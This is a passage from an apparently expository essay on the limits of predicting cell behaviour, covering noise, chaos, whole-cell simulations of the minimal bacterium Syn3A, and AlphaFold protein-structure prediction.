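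Real proteins usually vary more than this. Cells often make them in bursts, because they can make many protein molecules from one RNA copy of a gene. Extrinsic noise also does not shrink as the number of molecules rises, as Genthon and Thomas (2026) explain in *Cell size control in bacteria is modulated through extrinsic noise*. Total noise was nearly 8% even in the least noisy strains that Elowitz and colleagues measured.

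Chance can change the amount of a protein in a cell by a third within one generation, without any growth of errors. In the atmosphere, by contrast, the random motion of air molecules is so slight that it could affect a storm only after growing enormously.

### How bacteria correct their size

The pull towards N in the equation is a simple form of correction, and bacteria correct their size in a similar way. Taheri-Araghi, Bradde and colleagues (2015), in *Cell-size control and homeostasis in bacteria*, followed hundreds of thousands of *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* cells in a "mother machine", a chip with narrow channels closed at one end. The cell at the closed end stays there for many generations, while its descendants wash out of the open end. Under constant conditions, the sizes of newborn cells typically varied by about 14%.

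Whatever its size at birth, a cell added the same amount on average before it divided. Suppose that amount is 2 micrometres of length, which is also the average length at birth. A cell born at 2.4 micrometres, 20% too long, grows to 4.4 and divides into two cells of 2.2. These grow to 4.2 and divide into cells of 2.1, whose daughters start at 2.05. The deviation has fallen from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. After n generations, a deviation d₀ has shrunk to

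dₙ = d₀ / 2ⁿ

If a cell's size at division is *a* times its size at birth plus a constant, each generation multiplies a deviation in birth size by *a*/2. Dividing at a fixed size (*a* = 0) would remove the deviation in one generation. Dividing after a fixed time in which every cell doubles in size (*a* = 2) would never reduce it, and chance differences would accumulate from one division to the next. Si and Le Treut (2019) note that size would diverge without any control. Deviations would grow exponentially, as errors do in a chaotic system, only if *a* were above 2. The measured value is close to 1, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.69 per generation.

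This doesn't make individual cells predictable for long, because each division adds new random differences. Knowing a cell's size at birth reduces the typical error in predicting its daughter's from 14% to about 12%, but hardly helps predict the size of descendants three generations later. The prediction horizon for size is therefore only two or three generations, or about an hour for *E. coli* in the richest food the team used. Beyond that horizon, a guess from the long-term average is still typically within 14%, whereas the same kind of guess about the weather would miss every storm.

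Biologists disagree about details that affect how quickly a deviation in cell size fades, but none of their measurements suggests that it grows. Taheri-Araghi and colleagues found that the whole distribution of added sizes was the same for cells born small and cells born large. Genthon and Thomas reanalysed those data and found that the average was the same, but that added size varied more among cells born larger. *Multigenerational memory in bacterial size control* (2022) describes experiments with pairs of sister cells in which deviations seemed to last for several generations, and suggests that averaging over many slightly different environments usually hides this. *Emergent Simplicities in the Living Histories of Individual Cells* (2024) reports that in steady growth the next size at birth depends only on the present one.

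### Chaos or chance?

Properties of a cell other than its size might still be chaotic. Irregular measurements are not enough to show chaos, because chance produces them too. One test estimates how many variables it would take to generate a record of measurements. As the calculation takes in longer stretches of the record, the estimate settles at a low number if a few variables following fixed rules produced the record, but keeps rising if the record is random. An earlier study had concluded that the time between divisions in a type of mouse leukaemia cell followed an essentially deterministic pattern from one generation to the next. *Intrinsic growth heterogeneity of mouse leukemia cells underlies differential susceptibility* applied this test to the same type of cell and found that the estimate did not settle, which points to chance.

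Chance also explains the behaviour of NF-κB, a protein that switches on immune genes. When a mouse cell receives a signalling molecule called TNF, NF-κB can move in and out of the nucleus every 90 to 100 minutes. Heltberg, Kellogg and colleagues (2016), in *Noise Induces Hopping between NF-κB Entrainment Modes*, gave cells regular pulses of TNF and saw the rhythm jump between two frequencies. In their simulations, chance made the rhythm keep one frequency for several cycles before switching to another, as it did in the real cells, whereas chaos made it jump among many frequencies and rarely keep one for more than a single cycle. Heltberg, Krishna and Jensen (2019), in *On chaotic dynamics in transcription factors and the associated effects*, predict chaos if the pulses are strong enough, but they base this only on a model.

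The best evidence for chaos in single-cell measurements comes from *E. coli* exposed to hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. Choudhary, Foster and Uphoff (2023), in *Chaos in a bacterial stress response*, modelled a row of bacteria in a mother machine with peroxide entering at the open end. Each cell makes enzymes that destroy peroxide, which also protects the cells further in. Peroxide slows growth, so the number of protective neighbours changes irregularly, which changes how much peroxide reaches the innermost cell. The model contained no randomness, but when the team shifted that cell's starting point in its cycle by 0.00025%, its enzyme levels followed the original run for about six hours and then diverged completely. If the difference became visible at around 10%, it had doubled roughly every 25 minutes.

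Choudhary and colleagues then used the model to find three changes that should turn chaos into regular oscillation, and tried each on real bacteria. They slowed growth by replacing glucose with glycerol, shortened the channels to hold fewer cells, and lowered the dose of peroxide. Regular oscillations appeared each time. These results would not be expected if the irregularity were pure chance, so they are much stronger evidence of chaos than irregular measurements alone.

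The evidence for chaos is still indirect. The team calculated Lyapunov exponents only for simulated cells, and did not start two real channels from almost identical states to see how fast they diverged. The estimated number of variables in the real data was about two whether or not the oscillations were regular, so that test supports the view that the cells follow fixed rules, but not that they are chaotic. A version of the model with random gene activity added also matched the experiments, as long as it kept the effects of growth and neighbours. When the team removed the neighbours from the model, the fluctuations stopped. The experiment is therefore evidence of chaos in a group of cells that affect one another, rather than in the chemistry of a single cell.

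### Eight years of plankton

Interactions between organisms also produced the clearest measured case of chaos in biology. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) analysed data from a 90-litre container of Baltic Sea water that a laboratory had kept at about 20 °C, with 16 hours of light a day, for more than eight years. It held bacteria, algae, small animals that ate the algae, and predators that ate some of those animals. Researchers counted the organisms twice a week, and the analysis covers 2,319 days. Although the temperature and lighting were kept the same throughout, the numbers of organisms rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more.

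The team fitted a neural network to the counts. For most species, forecasts a few days ahead accounted for 70 to 90% of the variation, but forecasts lost most of their skill beyond 15 to 30 days, or 5 to 15 generations. To measure error growth directly, the team searched the record for moments when the community was in nearly the same state and tracked how the counts then diverged. The nine series complete enough for this gave similar Lyapunov exponents, averaging 0.057 per day. Chance could also have driven the states apart, so the team calculated the exponent from the fitted network as well and got 0.04 per day, with a lower bound of 0.03.

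These exponents are evidence of chaos from two methods. The direct method cannot distinguish chaos from chance, and the network method works only if the network describes the community correctly. The close agreement among species also suggests that a single process drives them all. But the data come from one container, so they do not show how common chaos is in the sea.

Benincà and colleagues compare their horizon of 15 to 30 days with the two weeks usually given for weather, but the two limits have different causes. Their errors grow at a rate of 0.057 per day, which means they double only about every 12 days and grow just two- to sixfold before the forecast fails. The errors must therefore have been large at the start, in the counts, the fitted network or both. A forecast with half the starting error should last about 12 days longer, if the network is good enough. *Probing the limits of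 predictability* supports this. It used a weather-forecasting method that repeatedly corrects a model with new observations. When applied to a plankton experiment of more than 2,600 days, the method kept forecasts useful for longer. This horizon is therefore a practical limit, and the intrinsic one may be much longer.

### Genes that nobody understands

Even in the smallest bacteria, the functions of many genes are still unknown. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute presented syn3.0, a stripped-down bacterium with 473 genes. They did not know what 149 of them, nearly a third, did. *Minimal cells, maximal knowledge* (Lachance, Rodrigue and Palsson, 2019) put the number at 91. In 2026, Mushegian and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the 438 protein-coding genes, or roughly 65, still had unknown functions.

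Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, report that researchers have now assigned functions to all 452 protein-coding genes in Syn3A. The counts differ partly because many of these assignments are predictions, based on a gene's resemblance to known genes or on the likely shape of its protein. Such a prediction may show that a protein is a transporter but not what it carries or how fast, and a simulation needs both details.

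The design of syn3.0 also shows how poorly biologists could predict the effect of removing genes. Their first minimal genome, based on what they already knew, did not produce a living cell. They then tested which genes the bacterium could lose and built a second design in eight segments. Bacteria with only one of the new segments lived, but bacteria with all eight did not. Some genes can stand in for each other, so a cell may survive the loss of either one but not of both.

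Syn3.0 lived, but its cells grew into odd shapes. Restoring 19 genes produced Syn3A, whose cells look much more normal. Seven of the 19 had to be present together for normal division. Four of those seven encode membrane proteins of unknown function, and a fifth encodes an enzyme whose target was unknown. A simulation based only on the understood genes would have left out most of these seven.

### Rate constants that the data do not fix

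Even when biologists know every reaction in a process, they may not know how fast each one runs. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of cell processes. In all of them, a few combinations of the rate constants strongly affected the results, while others could change enormously with almost no effect. Fitting such a model to data therefore leaves many of its constants uncertain, even when the data are plentiful and perfect.

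A model with two constants shows how this happens. Suppose a cell holds a steady 100 copies of a protein. It might make 100 copies an hour and lose each copy at a rate of 1 per hour, or make 1,000 an hour and lose them ten times as fast. Measuring the number of copies cannot distinguish these cases. In both cases, doubling production will raise the number to 200, so that prediction is reliable without knowing either constant. But if the cell stops making the protein, half of it will be gone after 42 minutes in the first case and after 4 minutes in the second.

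Gutenkunst and colleagues studied a model with 48 constants that describes how cells respond to growth signals. Fitting it to experiments left the individual constants very uncertain, yet the model could make precise predictions about a new experiment. Measuring the constants one at a time narrowed the predictions only when the measurements were extremely precise and nearly complete. A cell model can therefore be reliable for experiments similar to those it was fitted to, but fail when a drug or a deleted gene makes the outcome depend on a combination of constants that the data didn't determine.

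### Replaying evolution

Predicting a cell's descendants over thousands of generations is a different problem, because their genes change. Lenski's team had frozen samples of its *E. coli* at regular intervals, so it could restart evolution from earlier points, much like a twin experiment with living cells. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used these samples to find out why only one of twelve populations had begun to feed on citrate, and only after about 31,500 generations. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that made it possible or more likely.

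The replays supported the second explanation. No citrate-eating bacteria appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some cultures restarted from later samples evolved the ability again, but most did not. Some mutation before generation 20,000 had apparently made the change more likely. Someone who knew only the ancestor and its surroundings could not have predicted which population would change, or when.

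Other results of the experiment were much more repeatable. All twelve populations evolved larger cells and grew faster than their ancestor in the same food. Even citrate use evolves repeatably when conditions strongly favour it. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection*, gave the bacteria citrate with little or no other food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some after as few as 12 generations.

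## Simulations of a whole cell

Measurements of noise, size or gene function each cover one aspect of a cell, and a whole-cell model has to combine them in one calculation. If biologists have misunderstood a process or left it out, the simulated cell may grow too slowly or fail to divide. Modellers have come closest to simulating a complete cell with the simplest bacteria.

### From *Mycoplasma genitalium* to Syn3A

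Jonathan Karr and colleagues at Stanford University published the first whole-cell model in 2012. It simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes how the team divided the cell's activities into 28 modules, such as metabolism, DNA repair and making proteins. Each module used the mathematics that suited it and ran separately for one second of simulated time before the modules exchanged results. Simulating one division took about ten hours on 128 processor cores, roughly as long as the real cell takes to divide.

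Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a model of Syn3A in 2022. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, it used about 2,000 reactions to represent how the cell copies its DNA and makes and breaks down RNA and proteins. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments or known gene functions supported 98% of the enzyme reactions in its metabolism, but that 30 essential genes had no known function. The model treated the cell as well stirred, meaning a molecule was equally likely to be anywhere inside it. It predicted that the cell would double in 97 minutes, according to Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell, just on your laptop?*; real cells take about 105 minutes.

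The same group then simulated the molecules' positions as well. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 Syn3A cells in three dimensions from birth to division, each starting from slightly different conditions.

### How the parts work together

The model combines several methods because a cell contains a few copies of some molecules and millions of others.

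Proteins and RNA move on a lattice, a grid of cubes 10 nanometres wide. A newborn cell fills about 33,500 of them. Molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and can react when they meet. If D is how fast a molecule spreads and h is the width of a cube, then

hops per second in each direction = D/h²

A protein with a diffusion coefficient (D) of one square micrometre per second makes 10,000 hops a second in each of six directions, or nearly 400 million hops in a cell cycle. The simulation also sets the time of each reaction at random, so the numbers of rare molecules vary between simulated cells, as they do in real bacteria.

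Small molecules such as sugars are so numerous that their random fluctuations almost cancel out. For these the model uses ordinary differential equations, which give the same answer every time. Most of the reactions follow a version of a standard formula for enzymes:

rate = k E S / (K + S)

Here E is the amount of enzyme, S is the amount of the substance it works on, and k and K are constants that someone has to measure or estimate. Doubling S nearly doubles the rate when S is small, but hardly raises it when S is large, because all the enzymes are already occupied.

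The chromosome is a chain of about 54,000 beads, each standing for ten of the paired units that make up DNA. Its motion follows Brownian dynamics:

γ d**r**/dt = **F** + random push

In this equation, **r** is a bead's position, γ is the drag of the surrounding fluid, and **F** is the total force from neighbouring beads and anything the bead bumps into. The random push represents collisions with water molecules. The model also includes ring-shaped proteins called SMC complexes, which pull DNA into loops, and enzymes called topoisomerases, which let one strand pass through another. It represents topoisomerases by briefly weakening the repulsion between beads.

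The membrane's area depends on how many lipids and membrane proteins the cell has added. Stevens and colleagues count 1.3 million lipids, so a cell that doubles in 105 minutes has to add about 200 lipids a second.

These calculations alternate. The metabolic equations use the current number of enzymes from the lattice to calculate the supply of building blocks, which determines how fast the cell can copy its DNA. The chromosome's position determines where new RNA appears on the lattice. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the parts exchange data every fraction of a simulated second, although the simulation moves the chromosome only every four seconds.

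Getting them to run together was difficult. Yates reports that simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the computing time until Andrew Maytin, a graduate student, ran the chromosome on its own graphics processor. One of the last problems was working out how the moving membrane and DNA should affect each other. The Illinois-based Center for Quantitative Cell Biology reports that the 50 simulations used 15,000 hours of processor time (QCB 2026). This is 300 hours per cell, or about six days on two processors.

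### What the team predicted and what it supplied

The length of the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. The other results need more cautious interpretation, because the team had supplied some of them to the simulation in advance.

| Result | Simulation | Real cells | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to double | About 105 minutes | 105 minutes | Calculated from the production of lipids and membrane proteins |
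| Time to copy the DNA | About 46 minutes | In line with experiments | Mostly from a copying speed measured in a related bacterium |
| Copies of the DNA's starting point per copy of its end point | 1.28 | 1.21 | Follows from when copying starts and ends |
| Shape at division | Two equal spheres | Usually two equal spheres | Supplied from microscope images |
| Separation of the two chromosomes | Complete | Complete | Supplied by an artificial force |
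| Sharing of molecules between daughters | Close to a coin toss for each molecule | Not compared | Predicted from random motion |

The copying time, for example, was almost certain to agree. The chromosome has 543,379 base pairs, and two sets of copying machinery each copy half of it at about 100 base pairs a second. Unless the building blocks of DNA run short, this takes about 45 minutes whatever the rest of the cell does.

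The ratio in the next row is a weaker match than it looks. In the simulation, the cell has one copy of the starting point for 5 minutes and two for the next 100. It has one copy of the end point for 50 minutes and two for 55. Giving every minute equal weight, the ratio is 205/160, or 1.28. But a growing culture contains more newborn cells than cells about to divide, because each division produces two new ones. Allowing for this gives

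2^(45/105) ≈ 1.35

which is further from the measured 1.21. The real culture may have been starting to slow down, which would lower its ratio, so the difference does not prove the model wrong.

The doubling time is the most impressive result because it depends on hundreds of reactions that supply the membrane. But Yates writes that the team repeatedly compared the simulations with experiments and refined them, so the match is closer to a hindcast than to a forecast made in advance.

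A stricter test would be to predict the effect of a change before anyone measures it. A group in Madrid reported at JCVI's *6th Minimal Cell Workshop* (2026) that Syn3A grew faster without *ftsZ*, *sepF* and a neighbouring gene of unknown function, probably because making their proteins uses resources. A model that accounts for the resources used to make every protein should predict how much time the cell saves by not making these.

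The 50 runs resemble an ensemble forecast, but a weather ensemble starts from an estimate of the actual atmosphere on a particular day. Nobody can measure the entire contents of one living bacterium, so Thornburg and colleagues started from a typical cell. Their model therefore predicts how a population of Syn3A cells will vary, but not what a particular cell will do.

Some of that variation arises at division. If a cell has N copies of a molecule and each is equally likely to go to either daughter, a daughter receives N/2 copies on average, with a standard deviation of (√N)/2. If the cell has 1,000 ribosomes, each daughter gets 500 ± 16, a variation of about 3%. If it has ten copies of a protein, each daughter gets 5 ± 1.6, and in about one division in 500 one daughter gets none.

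According to QCB, the start of DNA copying also depended strongly on where molecules were, as did the competition for RNA between ribosomes and the enzymes that destroy it. A well-stirred model cannot represent either effect.

### How the simulated cell divides

The program draws the dividing cell as two overlapping spheres that move apart, without simulating a force that pinches it in two. Images of 1,319 cells of Syn3B, a close relative, confirmed that the bacterium usually divides symmetrically. In *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), the cell grows as a sphere for 65 minutes, until its radius has gone from 200 to 252 nanometres and its volume has doubled. Its surface area has increased by only 59% by then, because a sphere's surface grows more slowly than its volume, but two daughters of the original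 size need twice the original area. For the next 40 minutes, the volume stays the same while the spheres move apart and the membrane grows until its area has doubled too.

The model therefore calculates when the cell has enough membrane to divide, but the modellers decide how it divides. If the team deleted the seven genes that Syn3A needs for normal division, the simulated cell would still divide into two spheres. This also limits what researchers can learn from the model about genes of unknown function. The simulated cell expresses all 493 genes, but proteins with no known function can only use up materials and take up space.

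In the 50 simulations, the chromosomes did not separate by themselves, so the team pushed them apart with an added force of about 12 piconewtons. This force is not known to correspond to anything in the cell. Many bacteria have proteins dedicated to separating chromosomes, but Syn3A lacks the usual ones.

Maytin and colleagues later looked for a way to do without the force. They replaced metabolism with simple growth curves and tried 27 combinations of the number of SMC complexes (N), the speed at which each makes a loop (v) and the time it stays on the DNA (τ). The best guide to success was the loop coverage, where L is the length of the chromosome:

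loop coverage = N v τ / L

Coverage is roughly the share of the chromosome that the complexes would pull into loops. The chromosomes generally separated when coverage was above 1. In the original model, 50 complexes worked at 500 base pairs a second but let go after 4 seconds, which gives a coverage of 0.18. With 20 complexes that stayed on for 100 seconds, coverage was 1.84 and the chromosomes separated without any artificial force. Two more extreme combinations with the same coverage, one with many small loops and one with a few big ones, did not separate the chromosomes in time, so coverage does not fully explain separation.

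This is good evidence that loops and topoisomerases could separate the chromosomes, but not that they do so in the real cell. The speed of Syn3A's SMC complexes is unknown. In other bacteria it is often similar to the speed of DNA copying, which in Syn3A would be about 100 base pairs a second. The simulated chromosomes failed to separate at that speed. The number of complexes is also uncertain. One survey of Syn3A's proteins found about 202 copies of the SMC protein, and another found 48.

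The simulated chromosome also tended to shrink into a tight ball, whereas images of real cells show it spread through the whole interior. Maytin and colleagues countered this by temporarily tripling the width of the beads. Even so, the DNA pushed the ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, which the images do not show. The researchers suspect the model may lack electrical forces. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) supports an electrical explanation.

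Other researchers are trying to calculate the shape of the dividing cell instead of supplying it. Physicists usually describe the energy it takes to bend a membrane as

E = (κ/2) ∫ (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ − c₀)² dA

Here κ is the membrane's stiffness, R₁ and R₂ describe how sharply it curves in two directions at each point, and c₀ is the curvature it would have if no forces acted on it. For a naturally flat membrane, c₀ is zero and a sphere of any size has a bending energy of 8πκ. Two spheres then have twice the bending energy of one, so dividing the cell requires a force. If c₀ instead matches the curvature of the daughter cells, they have no bending energy, and the membrane may divide without being squeezed.

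At the October 2026 workshop, Maytin, Ron Acda and Luthey-Schulten reported that they could reproduce complete division cycles by varying such properties, as well as the filaments and inward buds that Syn3A sometimes forms. Their simulation of the ring that the protein FtsZ builds around the middle of many dividing bacteria was still preliminary. Syn3A may not need that ring, since the Madrid group found that most cells stayed spherical and about the same size after losing the gene for FtsZ.

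### Other missing parts

The 50 simulations left out polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read one RNA molecule at once. ScienceBlog reports that, as a result, the simulated cells made too few copies of some proteins, especially large ones.

The model also has to handle genes that the cell copies together into one long RNA. In Syn3A, a third of protein-coding RNA comes from one group of 21 genes for ribosomal proteins. Copying them together helps the cell make matching numbers of these proteins. Enguang Fu and colleagues told the workshop that they had added this process to the model by tracking enzymes as they read DNA along the chromosome.

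Many enzymes speed up or slow down when another molecule attaches to them. Existing models of Syn3A ignore this control, which may affect how the simulated cell responds to food. In the Madrid group's model without it, small changes in the glucose outside the cell could switch the metabolism abruptly between three states. Adding the control to two enzymes made the changes more gradual. A model can therefore match normal growth but still be wrong about a cell that is short of food.

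### What the model says about self-making

The 2026 paper *From Maps to Metabolism* held that no computation can replicate the way a cell produces itself. The Syn3A model is evidence against one reading of that claim. Simulated enzymes make some of the membrane's lipids, simulated ribosomes make their own proteins and the membrane's, and some of the membrane proteins bring in the food that keeps the enzymes and ribosomes working. The calculation can run despite Rosen's loop of causes because it starts with a cell that already has a membrane and ribosomes.

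But the model does not yet show a cell reproducing entirely through simulated processes. The team supplied the shape of the dividing membrane and the force that separated the chromosomes, both central to what critics say a computer cannot capture. Still, both gaps look like missing rules rather than uncomputable ones. Within months, the same group found a way to separate the chromosomes without that force and began to calculate the membrane's shape.

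Each of the 50 runs also covers only one cell cycle. Starting new runs from the daughters would be a harder test, because small faults could build up over generations. Suppose the simulated cell makes 10% too few ribosomes, and the number it makes is proportional to the number it already has. It would then reach 1.9 times its starting number instead of twice, and each daughter would start with 95% as many as its mother did. After 14 generations, each cell would start with fewer than half as many ribosomes as the first cell. SpudCell's breakdown after five generations showed that a cell can divide successfully and still be unable to sustain itself.

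The simulation also supplies some lipids from outside. This is accurate, because real Syn3A cells take in most of their lipids ready-made, including the cholesterol that makes up about 60% of the lipid molecules in the membrane.

Better agreement with experiments would not settle the separate question of whether a program can be alive.

### Simulating the cell atom by atom

A more direct approach, called molecular dynamics, would calculate the forces on every atom. It would not need separate rules for how proteins collide or how the membrane bends, because these would follow from the forces.

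Stevens and colleagues built their model of Syn3A as a starting point for such a calculation. To reduce the computation, they combined up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens into one bead, which turned more than six billion atoms into 561 million beads, about 447 million of them water. Software converted the predicted shapes of 451 of the cell's 452 proteins into beads, and another program packed the proteins around the chromosome and ribosomes without overlaps. The model included only about 55% of the cell's small molecules and no loose strands of RNA. It used five common types of protein complex to represent everything in the membrane.

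In 2023 Stevens and colleagues could not run a simulation of the whole cell because the main program for such simulations had trouble with hundreds of millions of beads, particularly with a molecule as large as the chromosome. JCVI's *4th Minimal Cell Workshop* (2024) still listed the simulation as an ongoing effort. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) uses a version half as wide as the real cell, with 7,193 proteins instead of about 60,000. Halving the width reduces the volume to an eighth, so the proteins are almost as crowded as they would be at full size.

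The length of time to be simulated is a greater obstacle than the size of the cell. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to recalculate the forces about every two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). *In situ structure and organization of the influenza C virus surface glycoprotein* uses steps of this length for a single viral protein. At that rate, simulating one cell cycle would take the 100 million years mentioned earlier. Using beads instead of atoms makes the simulation about a thousand times faster, but it would still take 100,000 years. Finishing in six days would require a computer about six million times faster again, or nearly 23 doublings in speed. Adding processors doesn't help much, because they can divide up the atoms but can't work on different steps at the same time, since each step depends on the one before.

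The lattice model avoids most of this work. QCB gives its size as 200,000 particles, compared with two billion in the largest molecular simulations. A protein in the earlier example also hops only once every 17 millionths of a second, about eight billion times as long as an atomic time step. However, researchers have to supply the model's reaction rates.

Molecular dynamics with beads cannot replace those rates. It normally keeps every chemical bond fixed, so an enzyme in the model can reach its target but cannot change it. The simulated cell could not digest sugar or build a protein, however long the simulation ran. Researchers therefore use these models for brief moments, such as before, during and after division, and rely on the lattice model to connect those moments.

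### Building membranes from microscope images

A molecular simulation also needs a realistic membrane to start from. The best images come from cryo-electron tomography, in which researchers freeze a cell almost instantly and combine electron microscope images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. The microscope cannot view the sample from every side, so pieces of membrane can be missing from the picture, according to Helmholtz Munich's *KI-gestützte Analyse von Zellmembranen*.

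In September 2026 a German and Swiss team presented MemBrain v2, an AI tool that finds the membranes in these pictures and locates proteins in them. According to the Biozentrum of the University of Basel (*Weeks of work in a few hours*, 2026), the tool does in hours what used to take people weeks.

*Helfrich Monte Carlo Flexible Fitting* fills the gaps with another method, which represents the membrane as a flexible surface and combines the image with the energy needed to bend that surface. The surface follows the image where it is clear, and if part of the membrane is missing from the image, the bending energy favours a smooth connection between the visible parts. The method has produced complete surfaces for whole cells of *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, another small bacterium.

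Software can then cover the surface with molecules. *TS2CG as a Membrane Builder* (Schuhmann, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that puts each lipid and protein where the curvature suits it. CSC's *Bioexcel webinar* presents surface fitting, the membrane builder and molecular dynamics as steps in one process.

Measurements of a frozen cell could give a simulation a starting state, something like the analysis that starts a weather forecast. But freezing kills the cell, so nobody can find out what it would have done next. Modellers who start from a frozen cell can compare their results only with other cells, whereas forecasters can check a forecast against the weather that follows.

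### How much harder a human cell would be

The table compares Syn3A with a typical human cell, using round figures.

| | Syn3A | Human cell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding genes | 452 | 20,000 | 44 |
| Pairs of DNA units | 543,000 | 6 billion | 11,000 |
| Volume at birth, in cubic micrometres | 0.034 | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Cell cycle | 105 minutes | 24 hours | 14 |

If the computing time rose in proportion to the volume and the length of the cell cycle, simulating one human cell on the same two processors would take more than 13,000 years. However, processors can divide the volume among themselves, though not the time steps. With 60,000 times as many processors and no time lost in communication, the simulation would take about 12 weeks. This estimate is optimistic, but it suggests that computing power might not be the main obstacle for long.

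The missing measurements are a bigger problem. Plenty of Room notes that even for Syn3A the team had to borrow data from other bacteria. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of genes. The 452 proteins of Syn3A can form about 100,000 pairs, while 20,000 proteins can form 200 million. Most pairs never interact, but researchers have to find the ones that do and measure how fast they react. Human cells also cut and rejoin their RNA, attach chemical tags to proteins that change what they do, and respond to signals from other cells. Each of these adds rates that a model of Syn3A growing alone in a rich broth mostly doesn't need.

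## What AlphaFold predicts and what it leaves out

Simulating a human cell would require information about thousands of proteins, including their shapes. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold usually predicts one in minutes or hours, and the bead model of Syn3A relied on predicted shapes. This success gives some reason to hope that learned models could do the same for whole cells, but how much depends on which obstacles AlphaFold solved and which don't arise in predicting protein shapes.

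### The folding problem

A protein begins as a loose chain of amino acids and folds into its working shape, often in less than a second. Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded by itself. The sequence of its amino acids must therefore be enough to determine its shape. The protein folding problem is to work out a protein's shape from its sequence and to explain how the chain reaches that shape.

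In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal, an American molecular biologist, pointed out that a chain could not find its shape by trying every possibility. Suppose it has 100 links and each link can take three positions. The number of possible shapes is

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

At ten million million shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

Proteins fold quickly because parts of the chain that are nearly right tend to hold together, and later changes build on them. If the chain changed one link at a time, and each link stayed put once it was right, 300 tries would be enough.

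Molecular dynamics could in principle follow the whole process, but simulating a microsecond to a millisecond of motion takes a billion to a trillion steps, according to *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*. Small errors in the calculated forces can also make the wrong shape look more stable than the right one.

### From related sequences to a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Its main inputs are the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms.

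Related proteins usually have similar shapes, so differences between their sequences contain clues about which amino acids touch. Suppose that among 100 related proteins, 50 have a positive charge at position 20 and 50 have a negative charge at position 75. If the two positions were independent, about 25 proteins would have both charges. If 45 have both, the positions probably affect each other, perhaps because the charges attract. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of such linked pairs are close together in the folded protein.

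AlphaFold 2 keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. It passes them through 48 blocks of calculation, and each block uses each table to update the other. The design also encourages the pairs to fit together in space. If A is 4 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 9 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.)

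The last part of the network converts the table of pairs into coordinates. It treats the amino acids as separate pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place. The result goes back through the whole network three more times to improve it.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. The archive held about 100,000 different proteins. DeepMind then used a trained version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more, and used the most confident predictions as extra training examples.

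AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby atoms will match the real ones. Predictions that score above 90 usually agree closely with experiment, and above 70 the path of the chain is usually right. For 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the predicted scores were on average close to the actual ones.

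### AlphaFold 3 and molecules that bind together

Proteins carry out most of their functions by binding to other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers call this co-folding, because the program predicts the protein's shape and its partner's position at the same time.

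AlphaFold 3 relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 and produces coordinates with a diffusion model. During training, DeepMind added random shifts to the atoms of known structures, and the network learned to undo them. It learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small shifts and the overall shape from large ones. To make a prediction, the program starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps.

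On version 2 of PoseBusters, a standard set of proteins bound to small molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases. The figure rose to 93.2% when the program was also given the pocket where the molecule binds, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. A standard program based on physical forces reaches about 60% when given the pocket.

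AlphaFold 3 makes some basic chemical errors. In 4.4% of its predictions for the PoseBusters benchmark, it replaced part of a molecule with its mirror image. In its predictions for some large complexes, whole protein chains overlapped.

### Blind tests since 2020

Researchers test structure predictors in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Like the AI Weather Quest, it is a blind test. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to publish, and submit predictions before anyone outside those laboratories knows the structures.

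A common measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation. After laying the predicted structure over the real one, the assessors measure the distance d between the predicted and real positions of each of N atoms:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

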